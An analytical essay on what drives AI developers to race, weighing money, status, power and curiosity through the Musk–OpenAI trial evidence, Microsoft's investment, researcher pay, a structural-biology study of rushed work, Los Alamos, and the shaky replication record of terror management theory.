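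On 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also criticised themselves for letting the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and for not pressing the question of control because "we thought that our equity is good enough". Musk ended the talks the same day.

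This is stronger evidence about money than anything in Brockman's journal, because it describes a specific harm and because two founders wrote it against their own interest, to the people best placed to use it against them. They believed that the wrong structure could let one man become a dictator, and they kept quiet for a time partly because they liked their share of the company. They also admitted to being afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners. They did eventually object, and offered to give up their equity and personal control if that would save the partnership.

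### What a line from a journal can prove

The trial's best-known sentence comes from an entry by Brockman, which Local News Matters dates to August 2017 and Fortune (2026) to September. He wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought agreeing to what Musk wanted would "nuke" the founders' freedom to choose as well as their finances. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman had told Musk only days earlier that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

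Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI, for which he had paid nothing, was worth close to $30 billion. He said a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Musk's lawyer asked whether he had given the extra $29 billion back to the nonprofit, and Brockman conceded that he had not.

A journal sentence picked out by an opposing lawyer is poor evidence of how much its author cared about money, because the lawyer was looking for the most damaging lines and people write down many thoughts they never act on. Another entry, from 6 November 2017, shows how much the selection matters. In it, Brockman admits that Musk could correctly accuse the others of not having been honest with him about "still wanting to do the for profit just without him". In a ruling quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence*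 (2026), the judge wrote that such notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". OpenAI, which also chose its extracts to win the argument, printed more of that day's notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In them, Sutskever says that he could be happy in a nonprofit and the founders worry about raising enough money.

The $1 billion line shows that Brockman considered a large personal fortune when making his decision. He was writing for himself and had no reason to invent an interest in money. To judge how much money mattered to him, we would need a case where he had to choose between getting richer and serving the mission. Refusing Musk's terms was not such a case, because by Brockman's own account it protected both his freedom to choose and his finances.

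Comparing founders gives a rough idea of how they would act without the prospect of great personal wealth. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, although he had a small indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund. The company raced no less hard under him. Musk was already very rich. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, but later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for-profit. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and Anthropic's other co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

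None of this rules out greed. The founders may not keep their pledges, a fifth of a multibillion-dollar fortune is still a fortune, and rich people often want more. But it seems unlikely that the founders in these cases would have stopped racing if they had expected only a good salary, though they would still have needed somebody to pay for the computers.

### Why Microsoft paid

Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, in 2019. A few weeks before the deal, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and co-founder, Bill Gates, about the scale of the ambition at OpenAI and at Google's two AI laboratories. Confino (2024) reports that Scott was "very, very worried" about rivals' progress. Nadella forwarded the email to Microsoft's finance chief, commenting that it explained "why I want us to do this" (*Thoughts on OpenAI*,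 Nadella and Scott, 2019).

Nadella still feared falling behind in April 2022. While preparing to invest another $10 billion, he wrote in an email that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. IBM had used Microsoft's software in its personal computers, and Microsoft outgrew it. GeekWire, which reported the email from the trial, also describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Nadella said in court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

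An investor can find such a bet attractive even when failure is the likeliest outcome. If Microsoft can lose at most $13 billion and would receive either $92 billion or nothing, it breaks even when the chance of success is 13/92, or about 14%, ignoring the time it takes to be paid. If the technology caused a catastrophe, nearly all of the harm would fall on people who had no share in the gains, and Microsoft's calculation doesn't include that harm. An investor acting reasonably in its own interest can therefore back a project that would be a terrible bet for humanity.

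OpenAI's founders had foreseen part of this problem, and the company capped investors' profits to protect its mission. In a 2022 message to Musk, Altman defended this structure partly because it "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". But the cap on Microsoft's return was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would roughly double it in four years. OpenAI then removed the cap in a 2025 restructuring, as it needed more capital.

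Microsoft's reasons also show that money is hard to separate from competition. The company feared Google partly because losing to it would cost money. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, told the court that AGI's potential value creates enormous incentives to be the "first mover" and may make safety "a secondary consideration". Under cross-examination, he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla were developing AGI.

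### Bills that fall due whatever anyone wants

By 2026 the sums were far larger. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it earned, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion and its operating loss was only $567 million, according to a securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The filing also listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Paying for them would take all of Anthropic's revenue for about 13 years at the third quarter's rate. In November 2025, Altman had put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

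Commitments on this scale make sense only for a company that expects to grow enormously. Data centres take years to build, so an AI company has to promise payment long before it knows what its customers will spend. If current revenue won't cover the payments, it must raise money from investors, who will pay a high price for shares only if they expect rapid growth. The company needs better models than its rivals to deliver that growth, so it orders more computing to train them. It would owe the same payments even if its chief executive lost all interest in wealth, and a chief executive who tried to stop paying might soon be replaced.

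The legal form of these companies gives them only limited protection from financial pressure. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The directors can therefore legally put safety ahead of profit, but the company must still pay its suppliers what it has promised them. In May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, were also planning to sell shares to the public. This would add many investors with no particular attachment to the companies' missions.

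Financial pressure is partly independent of the race between companies. In the stag-hunt model, a developer that trusts its rivals to pause has no reason to continue, but a developer with large payments due may still have one. If every leading company stopped training better models on the same day, none would lose ground to the others, but each would still owe money for computing it had ordered because it expected to grow.

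How much a joint pause would hurt the companies financially depends on what their computing is for. They could keep selling their existing models and would save the cost of developing new ones. Anthropic's operating loss was about 3% of its revenue, so it might become profitable quickly. OpenAI would be much further from profit. A company could also renegotiate its contracts or rent out spare computers, although that would be harder if all its competitors were trying to do the same. Slowing down would be easiest before signing contracts, since each new commitment makes a later pause more expensive.

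The founders signed these contracts voluntarily, so their debts don't excuse everything that follows. But debt explains how a company can keep rushing after its leaders have come to regret it. Of the three claims about money, the one about capital is the best-supported explanation for the race's current speed.

### Do researchers follow the money?

Researchers can leave more easily than companies can cancel data centres, and many could earn a comfortable living elsewhere. One careless-sounding explanation for staying comes from a senior employee at an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50%. Asked why he continued, he said that in the meantime "I get to have a nice house and car". Ethics Unwrapped repeats the story from a 2024 New Yorker article by Andrew Marantz. It is a single anonymous remark and may have been a joke.

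There is better evidence that scientists will give up pay for work they like. The economist Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), using job offers to biologists finishing postdoctoral research. The most able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, so Stern held ability constant by comparing offers made to the same person. Employers that let their scientists publish offered about 25% less. The discount appeared only when he compared offers this way, and biologists choosing employers in the 1990s were not deciding whether to help build something they thought might kill everyone. But the result is evidence against the idea that researchers simply take the highest offer.

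OpenAI's early hiring suggests the same, with larger sums. OpenAI planned to warn recruits in its launch announcement that the pay was "low compared to what others will offer". In early 2016 it was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. One candidate, Andrew Tulloch, was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, so joining would have cut his pay by more than 60%. Brockman reported that Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the cut. Tulloch stayed at Facebook, but others joined OpenAI for less than they could have earned elsewhere.

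Money had some influence even when OpenAI launched. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" the next day, and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two years later, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay.

In 2025, Meta offered researchers far more money to leave their companies. Altman said it had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed that such offers were typical. Several OpenAI researchers moved to Meta. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. At Anthropic, according to Amodei, many people refused Meta's offers and some wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg. Tulloch, who by then had co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines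 Lab, reportedly rejected a package that could have been worth up to $1.5 billion. Meta called that description inaccurate, and Tulloch joined the company a few months later.

Such refusals don't prove that researchers care about more than money, because many of those who refused owned shares in a competitor. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion in September. Ignoring dilution, an employee who stayed and had shares worth $20 million in March would have had about $60 million six months later. Someone who turned Meta down might have been loyal to Anthropic's mission, distrusted Zuckerberg, or expected Anthropic to grow faster. Owning shares also gives employees a financial interest in Anthropic's continued growth.

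High pay may also affect where researchers work more than how much research gets done. When Meta hires a scientist from OpenAI, one company gains roughly what the other loses. Pay speeds up the whole field only if it attracts people who would otherwise work on something else, such as safety research or medicine, or keeps people who would otherwise leave. If salaries at every AI company fell to university levels, some researchers would leave, but Stern's discount and OpenAI's early recruits suggest that many would stay.

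Developers' motives are clearer when they give up equity to leave a company than when they stay and keep it. When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over its approach to safety, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. The prospect of losing the shares was not enough to keep him at OpenAI or make him agree to stay silent, though the company later let him keep them.

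## How much of it is about status, power and curiosity?

The need for capital doesn't explain why OpenAI's founders chose to compete for the lead. They may have wanted to be first, to control what the technology did, or to find out whether anyone could build it. One person can have all three motives, but each would lead to different behaviour.

A developer who wants status wants to be first and wants other people to know it. Such a person should hurry most when rivals are close and the prize is one that everybody admires, and should hate losing even to a rival whose AI is perfectly safe. A slowdown that froze the rankings might be acceptable to a company near the top. (Some psychologists regard the wish for lasting fame as a defence against death, but it would push a developer in the same direction whatever its origin.)

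A developer who wants power wants to decide what the technology does. They could let someone else take the credit, but they would not willingly hand a finished system to a government or an international body, however competent. People may also want to control AGI mainly because they dread living under someone else's control.

In the Armstrong model, teams cut safety because they value their own success above a rival's. The desire for status or power strengthens that preference, but curiosity alone hardly does, because people who only want to know whether something can be done, and how, would be largely satisfied if a rival did it and published the method. The exception is people who want the pleasure of solving the problem themselves. Curiosity could keep people working on a dangerous project for decades, but it doesn't explain well why they would hurry.

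### Credit and haste in structural biology

Nobody has a reliable score for how carefully an AI company works, so it is hard to measure how rivalry for credit affects the work. Such scores exist in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, along with measures of how well each model fits the experimental data. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used 20,434 of these structures to test whether competition to publish first lowers quality. Being first matters in this field. Teams that lost a race to publish received 21% fewer citations, according to *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025).

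Scientists hurry because of the competition they expect, which the database does not record. Hill and Stein therefore estimated how much acclaim each protein offered before anyone had solved it. They used facts a scientist would know in advance, such as the organism, the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other researchers would cite the result. Promising proteins attracted more competition. About 10% of those at the 90th percentile of predicted acclaim were in a race between teams working on the same structure, compared with about 6% at the 10th percentile.

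Teams also finished the promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the results were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The work typically took 1.8 years from collecting the data to depositing the structure.

The result barely changed when Hill and Stein controlled for a protein's size, which strongly predicts quality. This suggests that quality isn't lower just because important proteins are harder to solve. Quality also fell by about half a standard deviation when they compared projects led by the same person, so the drop isn't just due to careless scientists choosing glamorous projects.

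The best check was a comparison with publicly funded structural-genomics groups, whose scientists had less to gain from being first. These groups aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and seldom publish papers about them.

| | University and industry laboratories | Structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures that appeared in a published paper | 83% | 19% |
| Time spent on promising proteins, compared with unpromising ones | 2.5 months less | nearly 2 months more |
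| Quality of promising proteins, compared with unpromising ones | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.3 standard deviations lower |

The two kinds of scientist did about equally good work on unpromising proteins. If both faced the same technical difficulties, competition for credit explains about 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviations. Hill and Stein think the true figure may be higher, because the genomics groups may also care about being first.

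This comes close to showing how scientists behave without the status motive. The genomics groups, who had less interest in credit, deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average, largely because they rarely stopped to write a paper. But they didn't rush the proteins that everyone else was competing to solve first.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment, asking 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, while those told that a rival was unlikely expected to take 17. The likely rival had much less effect on the checks they planned, lowering an index of these by 3.4%. A larger survey of scientists in other fields found broadly similar results, although fewer than one in ten of those invited completed it.

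The result carries over to another field only if researchers there agree on which projects matter most, lose a lot by coming second, and do worse work when they have less time. The leading AI companies agree on what matters most, since they are all trying to build AGI. A company that comes second can lose customers, investors and staff, although one that is a few months behind can still catch up.

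It is harder to show that haste makes their systems less safe. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, said that AI teams had several times had to "cut corners and skip steps" to launch before a competitor (Pillay, 2025, *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*). She did not name the teams. Her account fits the biology, but a launch date affects revenue as well as reputation.

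Biologists can also repair a rushed structure, whereas nobody could redo an AI project that had killed everyone. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

The remedies would also be difficult to apply to AI companies. SIEPR's *Race to the bottom*, a Stanford policy brief on the study, suggests funding collaborative projects that share credit, and praises journals that agree to publish the runner-up. Journals can choose to reward second place, but customers have no reason to buy the second-best AI system.

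### Oppenheimer's "technically sweet"

The best-known statement about scientific curiosity and dangerous technology comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. At a 1954 hearing about his security clearance, he testified, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" (transcript in Polenberg, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002). He added that people argued about what to do with it only after the technical success, and that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb.

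Oppenheimer had a reason to say this. According to the documentary *The Day after Trinity*, the government had accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb on technical, political and moral grounds. It suited his defence to suggest that scientists drop their objections once a design looks good enough.

But Oppenheimer had said something similar when he had no charges to answer, in a speech to Los Alamos scientists on 2 November 1945 that the laboratory has published as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He went through the reasons people had given for building the bomb. One was that atomic weapons were less likely to lead to disaster if the United States developed them than if any other country did. AI companies now make much the same argument about themselves. Oppenheimer said that he believed these reasons and had given them himself. But in a passage reproduced by the National Museum of Nuclear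 Science & History, he said that the scientists had really done the job because it was "an organic necessity".

If Oppenheimer was right, the reasons the scientists gave were true and sincere, but they would have built the bomb even without those reasons. But he was speaking for many people, not all of whom accepted him as their spokesman. In *The Day after Trinity*, the physicist Freeman Dyson recalls that many Los Alamos veterans were angry when Oppenheimer later said that physicists had "known sin". They thought they had done an honest piece of technical work to win a war.

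### Los Alamos without a German bomb

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, because they feared Germany would get one first. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat said this was his only reason. Towards the end of 1944, it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. This is a natural experiment, because the main competitive reason for the work had gone while the laboratory, the scientists and the unsolved problem remained.

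Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once Germany was no longer a competitor. Some of the others may not have known what Rotblat knew about the German project. But they all knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945, and the bomb was not tested until July. According to the CERN Courier, it was also common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, yet remarkably few people questioned whether to continue.

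Rotblat later tried to explain why the others had stayed, in an essay extracted as *Rotblat Account*. The reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. They planned to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand would damage their careers. Rotblat considered all these people a minority with a social conscience. He thought most of their colleagues had no moral scruples and were happy to let others decide how to use their work.

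Curiosity was the leading reason only among the scientists who had doubts, and Rotblat gave no numbers. Security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so he relied on conversations from before his decision and from many years later. People looking back may also have preferred to remember being curious rather than worried about their careers.

The war with Japan is a serious alternative to curiosity as an explanation for why scientists stayed on the project after Germany surrendered. Robert Krohn, who worked at Los Alamos, recalls in *The Day after Trinity* that the troops waiting to invade Japan expected enormous casualties and were glad of the bomb. A scientist with no curiosity could have stayed for their sake. Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist on the project, defended the original decision to build the bomb but thought it might have been good to stop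 after Germany's surrender.

The collapse of the German bomb project removed a competitive motive for many of the scientists, but the US government still had one. Rotblat recalled that in March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked Rotblat, who had thought he was working against the Nazis.

Momentum and loyalty probably mattered too. The site was isolated, and people could seldom leave it, even for a day. Priscilla McMillan, who has written about Oppenheimer, says in an interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that he ran the laboratory in a way that kept everybody there. She says he held weekly meetings where scientists could openly discuss all its work. She remembers hardly any departures, but she overlooks Rotblat's. Rotblat had fewer ties than most. He was still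 a Polish citizen, planned to return to Poland after the war, and had left his wife there.

This makes the experiment more informative about the staff than about the project. Many of the staff may have joined because they feared a German bomb, but they didn't need that fear to stay, and curiosity was one of the motives that replaced it. The project itself would probably have continued even if none of the physicists had been curious, because of the war with Japan and the government's interest in the Soviet Union. An AI researcher who says that China, or a careless rival, is the only reason to continue might also find another reason if that one disappeared.

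Scientists could satisfy their curiosity about the bomb by testing it. Once the July test showed that it worked, some lost interest in making more. Robert Wilson, one of the senior physicists, gave up his security clearance at the end of the war and did no further work on nuclear weapons. AI research has no equivalent test, because each new model makes people wonder what the next one could do.

### What moves the heads of AI companies

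Most claims about the motives of AI leaders are guesses by outsiders, but Musk has talked about his own. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent opponents of building superintelligence, quotes him from June 2025. He said he had dragged his feet on AI because he didn't want to make *The Terminator* real, but had then realised that it was happening with or without him. He could be a spectator or a participant, and "I'd rather be a participant". In another remark, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

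These remarks are unflattering, which makes them more believable than most explanations executives give. The first begins with the familiar argument that somebody will build the technology anyway, but that doesn't explain why Musk would rather participate than watch. Status, power and enjoyment of the work are all possible reasons. The second sounds more like curiosity, but he could have watched superintelligence arrive without founding a company to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such motives are the main factor at most laboratories, or a full explanation for Musk.

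Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, judges in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that Amodei is motivated to race "probably more so by glory and ambition than by strictly commercial incentives". His main evidence is the last paragraph of Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Amodei writes of courage and nobility and ends by warning that there is no time to lose. Häggström thinks Amodei sees himself as a superhero leading humanity to a glorious future.

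A rousing final paragraph is weak evidence of what drives its author, since people write such paragraphs for many reasons. Amodei's pledge to give away most of his wealth fits Häggström's judgement, but it fits a sincere wish to do good equally well. His calls for the whole industry to slow down don't settle the matter either, because someone who wanted glory could support a slowdown that left Anthropic near the front.

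Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful uses of technology, argues in the group's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025) that profit alone doesn't explain what the companies do, because the prospect of huge lawsuits over copyright and harm to children ought to deter them. His colleague Tristan Harris thinks they are racing for dominance. An executive who believes that the winner will "own the world" and that the losers will live under the winner's power for ever can dismiss almost any other harm as acceptable.

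This too is an outsider's inference, and the lawsuits don't prove much, because a company interested only in profit would also accept them if it expected to earn far more than they would cost. The fear of living under a rival's power has better support, because OpenAI's founders wrote about it privately when they quarrelled over control in 2017. Pillay reports that Mark Zuckerberg has publicly argued for distributing AI widely so that no single company or government controls it.

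Pillay also quotes Hassabis as saying that the people leading the technology carry "probably too much" responsibility, and notes that he has called for new international institutions to oversee it. This is some evidence that he doesn't simply want power. But he gives up little by asking for such institutions while governments show no sign of creating them. A better test would be whether he handed over control once they existed.

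### When rank has a price

Status is hard to distinguish from money as a motive for AI founders, because one of the most visible measures of an AI company's rank is what investors think it is worth. A founder who wants to be admired as the leader in AI and one who just wants to be rich will both try to raise that valuation in the same way.

Harris's description of the industry in *Ask Us Anything 2025* shows why the motives are hard to separate. A company launches an impressive model, which attracts users. It uses its user numbers to raise money from investors, then spends the money on researchers and computing. With those, and with data from its users, it trains a more impressive model, and the cycle repeats. Because prestige and money each help bring in the other, a founder who cares about only one still has to pursue both. Academic credit similarly leads to grants and promotion, so even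 the biologists in Hill and Stein's study may have been rushing more to secure their jobs than to win admiration.

Giving money away only partly separates the desire for money from the desire for status. Founders who donate most of their wealth show that they don't want to keep all of it, but their company's valuation and their place in the rankings stay the same. A choice between money and status would reveal more, such as an offer to lead a public AGI project on a civil servant's salary, or to sell the company to a rival that would take all the credit.

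Brockman and Sutskever came closer than most to such a choice in 2017, when they offered to give up their equity and control, but nobody accepted the offer, so they never had to give up either.

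## Does the fear of death shape behaviour the way psychologists have claimed?

According to the unconscious version of the mortality hypothesis, a founder's wish for a place in history may itself be a defence against the fear of death. Unlike most guesses about what motivates the heads of AI companies, this one comes with a developed theory and more than 800 studies.

### From Becker to terror management theory

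In *The Denial of Death* (1973), the cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that people cannot bear to face their own mortality, and that they build cultures and try to be heroes within them largely to avoid facing it. His argument was an interpretation of human life that could not be tested in a laboratory. According to the Ernest Becker Foundation's *Terror Management Theory*, the social psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed it into terror management theory in 1986.

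The argument starts from the drive to stay alive, which humans share with other animals. Humans can also think in symbols and imagine the future, so they realise that they will certainly die, perhaps at any moment and for reasons they cannot control. In this theory, the drive and the knowledge together would produce crippling terror if nothing held it back. One defence is a cultural worldview, a shared set of beliefs that gives life order and purpose. Another is self-esteem, which here means the conviction that one is living up to the standards of one's worldview.

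Both defences offer a way of surviving death. Many religions promise literal immortality in an afterlife. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* describes symbolic immortality as open to people even without an afterlife, because those who feel that their culture values them can expect to be remembered.

*When You Become a Superman* also describes the theory's distinction between conscious and unconscious defences. People who are consciously thinking about death push the thought away or tell themselves that it is a long way off. When the thought is active but no longer conscious, they defend themselves symbolically, by standing up for their worldview or trying to raise their self-esteem. The unconscious version of the mortality hypothesis depends on these symbolic defences.

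### A standard experiment

If people's worldview and self-esteem hold back their fear of death, reminding them that they will die should make them cling to both more tightly. This is called the mortality salience hypothesis, and it is the prediction psychologists have tested most.

*Are we truly special and unique?* (Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues, 2019) followed the usual procedure. The researchers gave 128 psychology students in Barcelona a stapled packet that supposedly contained two unrelated studies. The first consisted of personality questionnaires followed by two open questions. Half the students, chosen at random, described the emotions that thinking about their own death aroused, and then what they thought would happen to them as they died and once they were dead. The other half answered similar questions about dental pain, which is unpleasant but not life-threatening.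 Everyone then filled in a mood questionnaire, partly to create a delay.

In the "second study", the students read an essay arguing that humans are different from other animals, and answered six questions about it and its author on scales from 1 to 9. Students who had written about death were expected to like the essay more, because it sets humans apart from creatures that simply die. In the original experiment, published in 2001, people who had written about death did, by 1.13 standard deviations, but only 20 people took part in those two conditions. In Barcelona, the average rating was 5.84 after the questions about death and 5.67 after those about dental pain, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations that could easily have arisen by chance.

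This is much stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues calculated that their data were about 20 times more probable if the reminder of death had no effect than if it had an effect like the original one. The ratio fell to 2.6 when they compared no effect with a range of possible effects that gave more weight to smaller ones.

Other experiments replace the essay with a different measure, such as how much hot sauce participants give to somebody who disagrees with their worldview, or how much participants say they want children.

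### What happened when many laboratories tried

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) repeated a well-known 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues, which measured how people responded to praise and criticism of the United States after thinking about death. Some laboratories followed a protocol the original researchers had advised on, because researchers whose results fail to replicate often reply that the new team ran the experiment badly. Other laboratories designed their own version from the published description.

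After exclusions, the project had 1,550 participants from 17 laboratories. Thinking about death had no significant effect with either kind of protocol. The overall estimate was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). Klein and colleagues concluded that the 1994 result was a false positive, or that it depended on conditions that nobody fully understands or no longer exist.

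A result like this can change depending on whose data are excluded. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) therefore reanalysed the project's data, which were available before the final paper, under many combinations of exclusion rules and starting assumptions. Most combinations gave evidence against an effect, and the estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 standard deviations.

Smaller teams have also failed to find the effect. Sætrevik and Sjåstad, in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, looked for increased patriotism among 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory and 784 Americans online. They also measured attitudes such as willingness to help others. Neither experiment supported the theory. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, report a set of failed replications.

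Defenders of the theory dispute whether the failed studies met its conditions. *Many Labs 4* partly accepted this objection in a post for the Center for Open Science, saying that death reminders might affect people's defence of their worldview only in certain political climates or around catastrophes such as terrorist attacks. But the project also wanted a convincing new demonstration of the basic effect, with predictions and analyses fixed in advance, before anyone relied on it again. That seems fair, because if the effect appears only in rare conditions, it needs evidence from those conditions before anyone can use it to explain how companies behave over many years.

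### What 800 published studies are worth

Hundreds of published experiments have found that thinking about death changes behaviour, while a handful have failed to find the effect. In 2010, Burke and colleagues reviewed 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35, or a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations between people who had thought about death and those who had not. They saw no sign that researchers had published selectively.

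Selective publication can inflate the average effect. Mortality salience experiments have typically had about 28 people in each group. With groups that small, a difference must reach about 0.54 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals mostly print significant results, nearly every published effect will be at least that large, however small the real one is. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues found that results in the 2010 collection clustered just above the threshold for significance, as they would under selective publication. Correcting for it reduced the average correlation to 0.22.

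*Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) analysed a much larger collection of studies, between 643 and 825 depending on the method. Several statistical corrections for selective publication gave conflicting results. One method gave a moderate positive effect and another a slightly negative one, which would mean that thinking about death made people defend their worldviews less.

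Part of the conflict may come from a mistake. *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, a post on psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, reports that the team's effect-size data had treated F statistics as t statistics. When an experiment compares two groups, F is the square of t, so an F of 9 corresponds to a t of 3, and reading it as a t of 9 makes the effect look three times as large. After Schimmack recalculated the effects from a different coding of the same studies, the methods largely agreed on a small positive average.

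The estimates below are in standard deviations, with correlations converted so that they are comparable.

| Evidence | Estimated effect of thinking about death |
|---|---|
| 277 studies reviewed in 2010, at face value | 0.75 |
| The same studies, corrected by Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues | 0.45 |
| Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, selection model | 0.36 |
| Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, regression on precision | −0.11 |
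| Replication Index, using the recalculated effects | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| *Many Labs 4* | 0.07 |

Chen, Benjamin and colleagues advise researchers planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18, or about 0.37 standard deviations, and to follow expert guidance strictly. An experiment with 28 people per group would detect an effect of that size about 27% of the time, but would detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations only about 9% of the time. The team used a method called z-curve, which uses the published significant results to estimate how many unsuccessful studies are missing. They estimated that the experiments had on average an 8% chance of success, which is much closer to the 9% expected from the smaller effect.

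Chen, Benjamin and colleagues take these numbers to mean that some of the studies must reflect real effects, although many individual findings may be spurious. Schimmack, who helped to develop z-curve, argues in Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) that this is of little use if nobody can tell which ones those are. About 15 results are too strong for chance or selective reporting to explain, but calculation errors or fraud could have produced them. Inzlicht declared the field dead, then a week later published a rebuttal by his friend Steven Heine, who worked on the 2025 review, in *The Reports of Terror Management Theory’s Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2025).

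Some specialised reviews report more favourable results. *Terror Management Theory in the Consumer Domain* (Arendsen, Brugman and colleagues, 2025) found a small positive effect of 0.21 standard deviations on how consumers respond, though it was inconsistent across outcomes. So a small effect on some attitudes remains possible. But even the correlation of 0.18 that Chen, Benjamin and colleagues recommend is about half the average reported in 2010, and it does not show whether the effect lasts longer than an experimental session.

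### Priming a thought and changing what people do

The theory's defenders can point to one large success. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 students through 22 laboratories in 11 countries, following a plan fixed in advance. The students wrote about either death or dental pain, then did a word puzzle. In one version, they filled in the gaps in 25 words, six of which could be related to death. For example, COFF_ _ could become "coffee" or "coffin", and SK_ _L "skill" or "skull".

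Students who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words, or about one extra word for every six people. In another version of the puzzle, where students made words from a set of letters, the difference was 0.06. Both differences were statistically significant when the results from all the laboratories were combined, but few laboratories found a significant difference on their own.

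Writing about one's own death probably makes "coffin" come to mind a little more easily, just as writing about the sea presumably does for "boat". Terror management theory is the much stronger claim that thoughts of death create a need for protection, that people meet this need by defending their worldview or seeking esteem, and that they then act differently. The word puzzles test only whether thoughts of death come to mind. *Many Labs 4* tested whether people defended their worldview, and found no effect. Rife and colleagues suggest that both results could be right, because people can think about death without endorsing their culture's values any more strongly.

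They also offer a more favourable interpretation, that a short writing task may not bring death to mind strongly enough to trigger a defence. A cancer diagnosis or the death of a parent might. This is reasonable, and it means the failed experiments cannot show that fear of death never affects what people do. But it also weakens the evidence from the hundreds of published successes, because most of them used similar writing tasks.

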